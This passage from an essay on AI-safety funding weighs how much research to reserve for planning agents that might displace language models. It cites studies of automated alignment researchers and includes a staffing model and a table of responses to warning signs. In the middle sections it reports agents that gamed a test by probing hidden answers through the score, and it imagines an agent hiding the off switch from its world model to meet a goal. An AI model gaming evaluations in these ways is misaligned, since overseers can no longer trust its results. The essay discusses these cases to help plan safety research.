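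Ord also gives reasons to start some work early. Finding out which direction to take, training people and attracting them to a field are all worth more when there is more time to benefit from them. These reasons support running some cheap tests on planners early, even though most such tests could wait for a sign that planners are displacing language models. For example, a one-year experiment may show that the next three years of theory should go to successors rather than off switches, and waiting for the sign before starting the experiment would delay that theory.

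His last reason is serial depth, meaning that some research has stages that can't overlap. He was least certain of this one, and the business examples he knew of took a couple of years at most. The main evidence for ten-year lead times in agent foundations is therefore the slow progress on tiling agents, a topic that has always had few people working on it.

In Forethought's *Broad Timelines*, published in March 2026, Ord is more favourable to slow projects. He gives AI a one-in-five chance of transforming the world within five years, so a book that needs five years to have an effect keeps about 80% of its value. He guesses that someone whose best option takes five to ten years to produce results should still choose it about half the time. He also argues that the longer transformative AI takes, the less its technology will resemble today's. Planning agents are most likely to displace language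 models if transformative AI takes a long time, so research on planners may have more time than general AI forecasts suggest. Byrnes would answer that this time could still run out with almost no warning.

### Can a funder save the money instead?

Cook and Corlouer's results count against investing the reserve and spending it all when a sign appears. In their model, a funder divides spending between safety research and influence over AI developers, and may get a "fire alarm" shortly before AGI arrives. They assume that doubling research spending in normal times raises the growth of research by 23%, but that doubling it after the alarm raises output by only about 3.5%. By then people may be panicking, and the most useful work may be possible only inside a few secretive laboratories.

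Their standard alarm comes half a year before AGI. A sign of displacement should leave one to three years to act, so money spent after it would probably achieve more than they assume, though still less than money spent earlier. If training a theorist takes three years, extra money can't produce a new one in two.

Cook and Corlouer recommend spending 5% to 35% of available capital each year, depending on how soon AGI comes and how hard safety is. They put actual spending in 2022 at no more than 3%. They find that a funder who expects AGI soon should only occasionally save money for the possibility that it comes late. This weakens the case for a reserve that helps only in the long run, since preparing for displacement assumes that language models will take a while to reach AGI. Their model leaves out research funded by others, which they consider its biggest weakness.

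### Will AI systems soon do the research for less?

The best reason to wait is that AI systems may soon do alignment research quickly and cheaply. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues gave nine Claude agents the open problem of training a strong model using only a weaker model's judgements. A score of 0 meant no improvement on the weaker model, and 1 meant the strong model did as well as if it had learned from correct answers. Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning earlier methods and reached 0.23. The agents reached 0.97 within five days, with 800 hours of combined work that cost about $18,000.

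Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, extended this to ten common failures, such as deception and giving in to a user's mistaken beliefs. Agents proposed training methods, tried them on small language models and kept what scored best. On average, they overtook the best idea from experienced human researchers after six hours. The agents cost about $4 an hour in model fees, against $150 an hour for the people. The comparison favored the agents, because the 28 people each had up to eight hours to write down an idea and no chance to improve it after seeing results. The agents' methods also worked on larger models and on a test the agents had never seen.

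Cheaper research doesn't by itself shrink the reserve. If agents cut the cost of all alignment research to a tenth, the logarithmic model gives the same split as before, because multiplying the useful work by ten adds the same constant to the logarithm in both worlds. Falling costs do affect when to spend the reserve. If a planner experiment will cost a tenth as much in three years, a funder should mostly wait to run it, provided agents can do it well and three years remain.

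Many experiments on small planners would suit such research agents, because they are cheap and give a measurable result, such as how often a planner blocks its off switch. But somebody has to design the test first, and agents exploit weak tests. Wen and colleagues' agents worked out some of the hidden answers by changing one prediction at a time and watching the score. An agent asked to reduce switch-blocking might train a world model that can't represent the switch. Wen and colleagues conclude that the bottleneck in alignment research is moving from coming up with ideas and testing them to designing evaluations. That is a good reason to pay people now to design evaluations for planners.

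The results are also weaker outside the laboratory set-up. When Wen and colleagues tried one of their agents' best methods on a production-scale model, the gain was too small to distinguish from noise. Chen and colleagues had more success in an early study, in which Claude Sonnet 5 trained an unfinished version of the stronger Claude Opus 4.8. After about 60 hours, the unfinished version scored 65% on an automated audit, compared with 72% for the released model. Another edition of their paper, *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026), warns that the findings may not extend to open-ended research that is hard to check, and that alignment could improve more slowly than capability because the failures that matter most may show up only over days of work.

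Defenders of early theory reply that choosing problems and checking proofs will stay slow. The claim about proofs is getting weaker. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) counts proving a mathematical result among the tasks with clear standards of success. Although AI systems produce convincing but false proofs, a computer can check a proof written in a formal language. The computer can't check whether the theorem's definition of "off" matches what an operator means by switching off a robot.

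The part about choosing problems is stronger. Bowkis and colleagues list steering a body of research among the tasks on which human judgement is systematically flawed and hard to correct. Training agents to please human reviewers leaves the mistakes that reviewers are least likely to notice. Ord told Wiblin in 2026 that he thought current models may be able to improve a score step by step, but had not yet shown that they could produce rare creative ideas. Researchers in agent foundations have mostly been waiting for such ideas.

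Even here the evidence is mixed. Wen and colleagues' agents did much better when each started from a different assigned direction, but Chen and colleagues, who used a newer model, found that starting from a human researcher's idea made no difference. Agents may soon need little help choosing a method, but in both experiments people had already chosen what to measure.

A funder can reasonably leave most of the trial and error on small planners to future agents. But it has good reason to design the tests and state the theoretical problems precisely now, and to keep a few people who could recognise a wrong answer.

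### If nothing can help soon

A different argument would make the reserve much larger. The forum post *If no near-term alignment strategy, research should aim for the long-term* considers a researcher who is convinced that AI will probably cause a catastrophe soon and that no available approach can reduce the risk. This researcher should work on long projects, even though a catastrophe will probably interrupt them, because short ones are useless by assumption. The post's author doesn't hold this view. A commenter objects that people have tried too little for anyone to be confident that no available approach can reduce the risk.

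The logic is sound, but a funder who only half believes the premises should adjust only partly. Suppose there is a 10% chance that language-model research can't affect the outcome if language models keep their lead. Multiplying the weight on that world by 0.9 raises an effective 15% chance of displacement to just over 16%. If the chance that the research can't affect the outcome is 50%, the effective chance of displacement rises to 26%. MIRI's pessimism about technical research is closer to the 50% case.

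The argument also favours any other long project, so it is not a reason to fund classical theory for planners in particular. Founding a field, training researchers or working out how networks represent concepts could all qualify, whether or not planners ever matter.

### What this means for current staffing

Arb Research roughly estimates that 8 to 48 people work on classical theory and more than 600 work on language models, so classical theory accounts for about 1% to 7% of the combined total.

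For a project started now, the second version of the model gave a reserve of about 5% to 7% of the field at lead times of three to five years. In a field of 650 people, that is 33 to 46. There might already be about that many theorists, but few of them work on problems specific to planners. So the first step should be to pay some of them to work on those problems, before recruiting many more.

Cotton-Barratt (2015), in *Allocating risk mitigation across time*, provides a way to check this from the margin. He compared work for a future in which AI comes within 20 years with work for one in which it comes later. With logarithmic returns, the value of one more unit of work on the first, divided by its value on the second, is

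(ratio of probabilities) × (ratio of relevance) × (inverse ratio of total resources).

His colleagues' median guesses were 0.22, 1.5 and 10, which made work on the less likely future about three times as valuable as work on the more likely one. In a second model, where early work attracts more work later, work on the more likely future was about one and a half times as valuable. Individual guesses varied so much that using a different person's could reverse the answer, and he warned that the results depended heavily on the logarithm.

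A 15% chance that planners displace language models gives a probability ratio of 0.15/0.85, or 0.18. With 600 people working on language models and 30 on classical theory, the resource ratio is 20. If both kinds of work were equally relevant and nothing transferred between them, one more person on planners would be worth about 3.5 more people on language models. If nearsightedness cuts the relevance of planner work to 28%, an extra person is equally valuable on either, and at Ord's figure of one tenth, the extra person should work on language models. A transfer rate of 0.05 reduces the 3.5 to about 1.6, and a rate of 0.1 brings it close to 1.

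Most of these assumptions justify a modest expansion but not a large one. Ten more full-time researchers and twenty language-model researchers who each spend a day a week on planners would add 14 full-time equivalents. These 14 would cost between $2 million and $4 million a year at the salaries assumed earlier. Together with the 30 already in the reserve, they would make up about 7% of the field.

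These shares describe the whole field, so a single funder should consider what others already fund. Suppose the field needs a 6% reserve and has 3%. A funder who controls a tenth of all alignment money would have to spend 30% of its own budget to close the gap alone. Without coordination, several funders may each try to fill the gap and overshoot, or each may leave it to the others. They would do better to agree on who pays for which people.

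### What to do when signs appear

A funder should decide how to respond before the first sign appears, when it is easier to think clearly about false alarms. The table below starts from a 15% chance of displacement and updates the odds as signs appear. It assumes that each of the three early technical signs (long tasks, gains from scale and new environments) is twice as likely if displacement is coming as if it isn't, and that a leading laboratory's switch to planners is five times as likely. In every row after the first, the reserve is half the chance of displacement, as in the second version of the model.

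| Signs so far | Chance of displacement | Reserve | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 15% | 5–7% | Fund slow work, build tests and agree who would switch |
| One early sign | 26% | 13% | Run the prepared tests on the new planner and extend supervisors' contracts |
| Two early signs | 41% | 21% | Move part-time researchers to full time and set AI agents to work on the tests |
| Two early signs, and a leading laboratory switches | 78% | 39% | Seek access to its planners and start only work that can finish within two years |
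| Planners do intellectual work that language models can't | Close to 100% | About half | Apply whatever is ready and concentrate on oversight |

The likelihoods are guesses, and the three early signs aren't independent, since one breakthrough could produce all of them. A funder who sees them arrive together should treat them as only slightly stronger evidence than a single sign. Outsiders should also check any early sign, because a company that is raising money has an incentive to announce one.

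Money will be easier to move than people. Once two early signs have appeared, a 21% reserve in a field of 650 would mean about 136 people, far more than five experienced theorists could train in two years. Most of the new money should therefore go to engineers, who can start useful tests within months, and to computing for AI agents. The theorists' time will be the scarcest resource, so they should spend it choosing what to test and judging results, even if that means putting aside their own ten-year projects.

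Displacement is still less likely than not after two early signs, so the first responses should be easy to reverse. At that stage, one-year contracts are better than permanent posts, and language-model teams should keep their senior staff. The funder should let the extra contracts end and return to the smaller reserve if two years pass without another sign, or if language models learn to do what made the planners look special.
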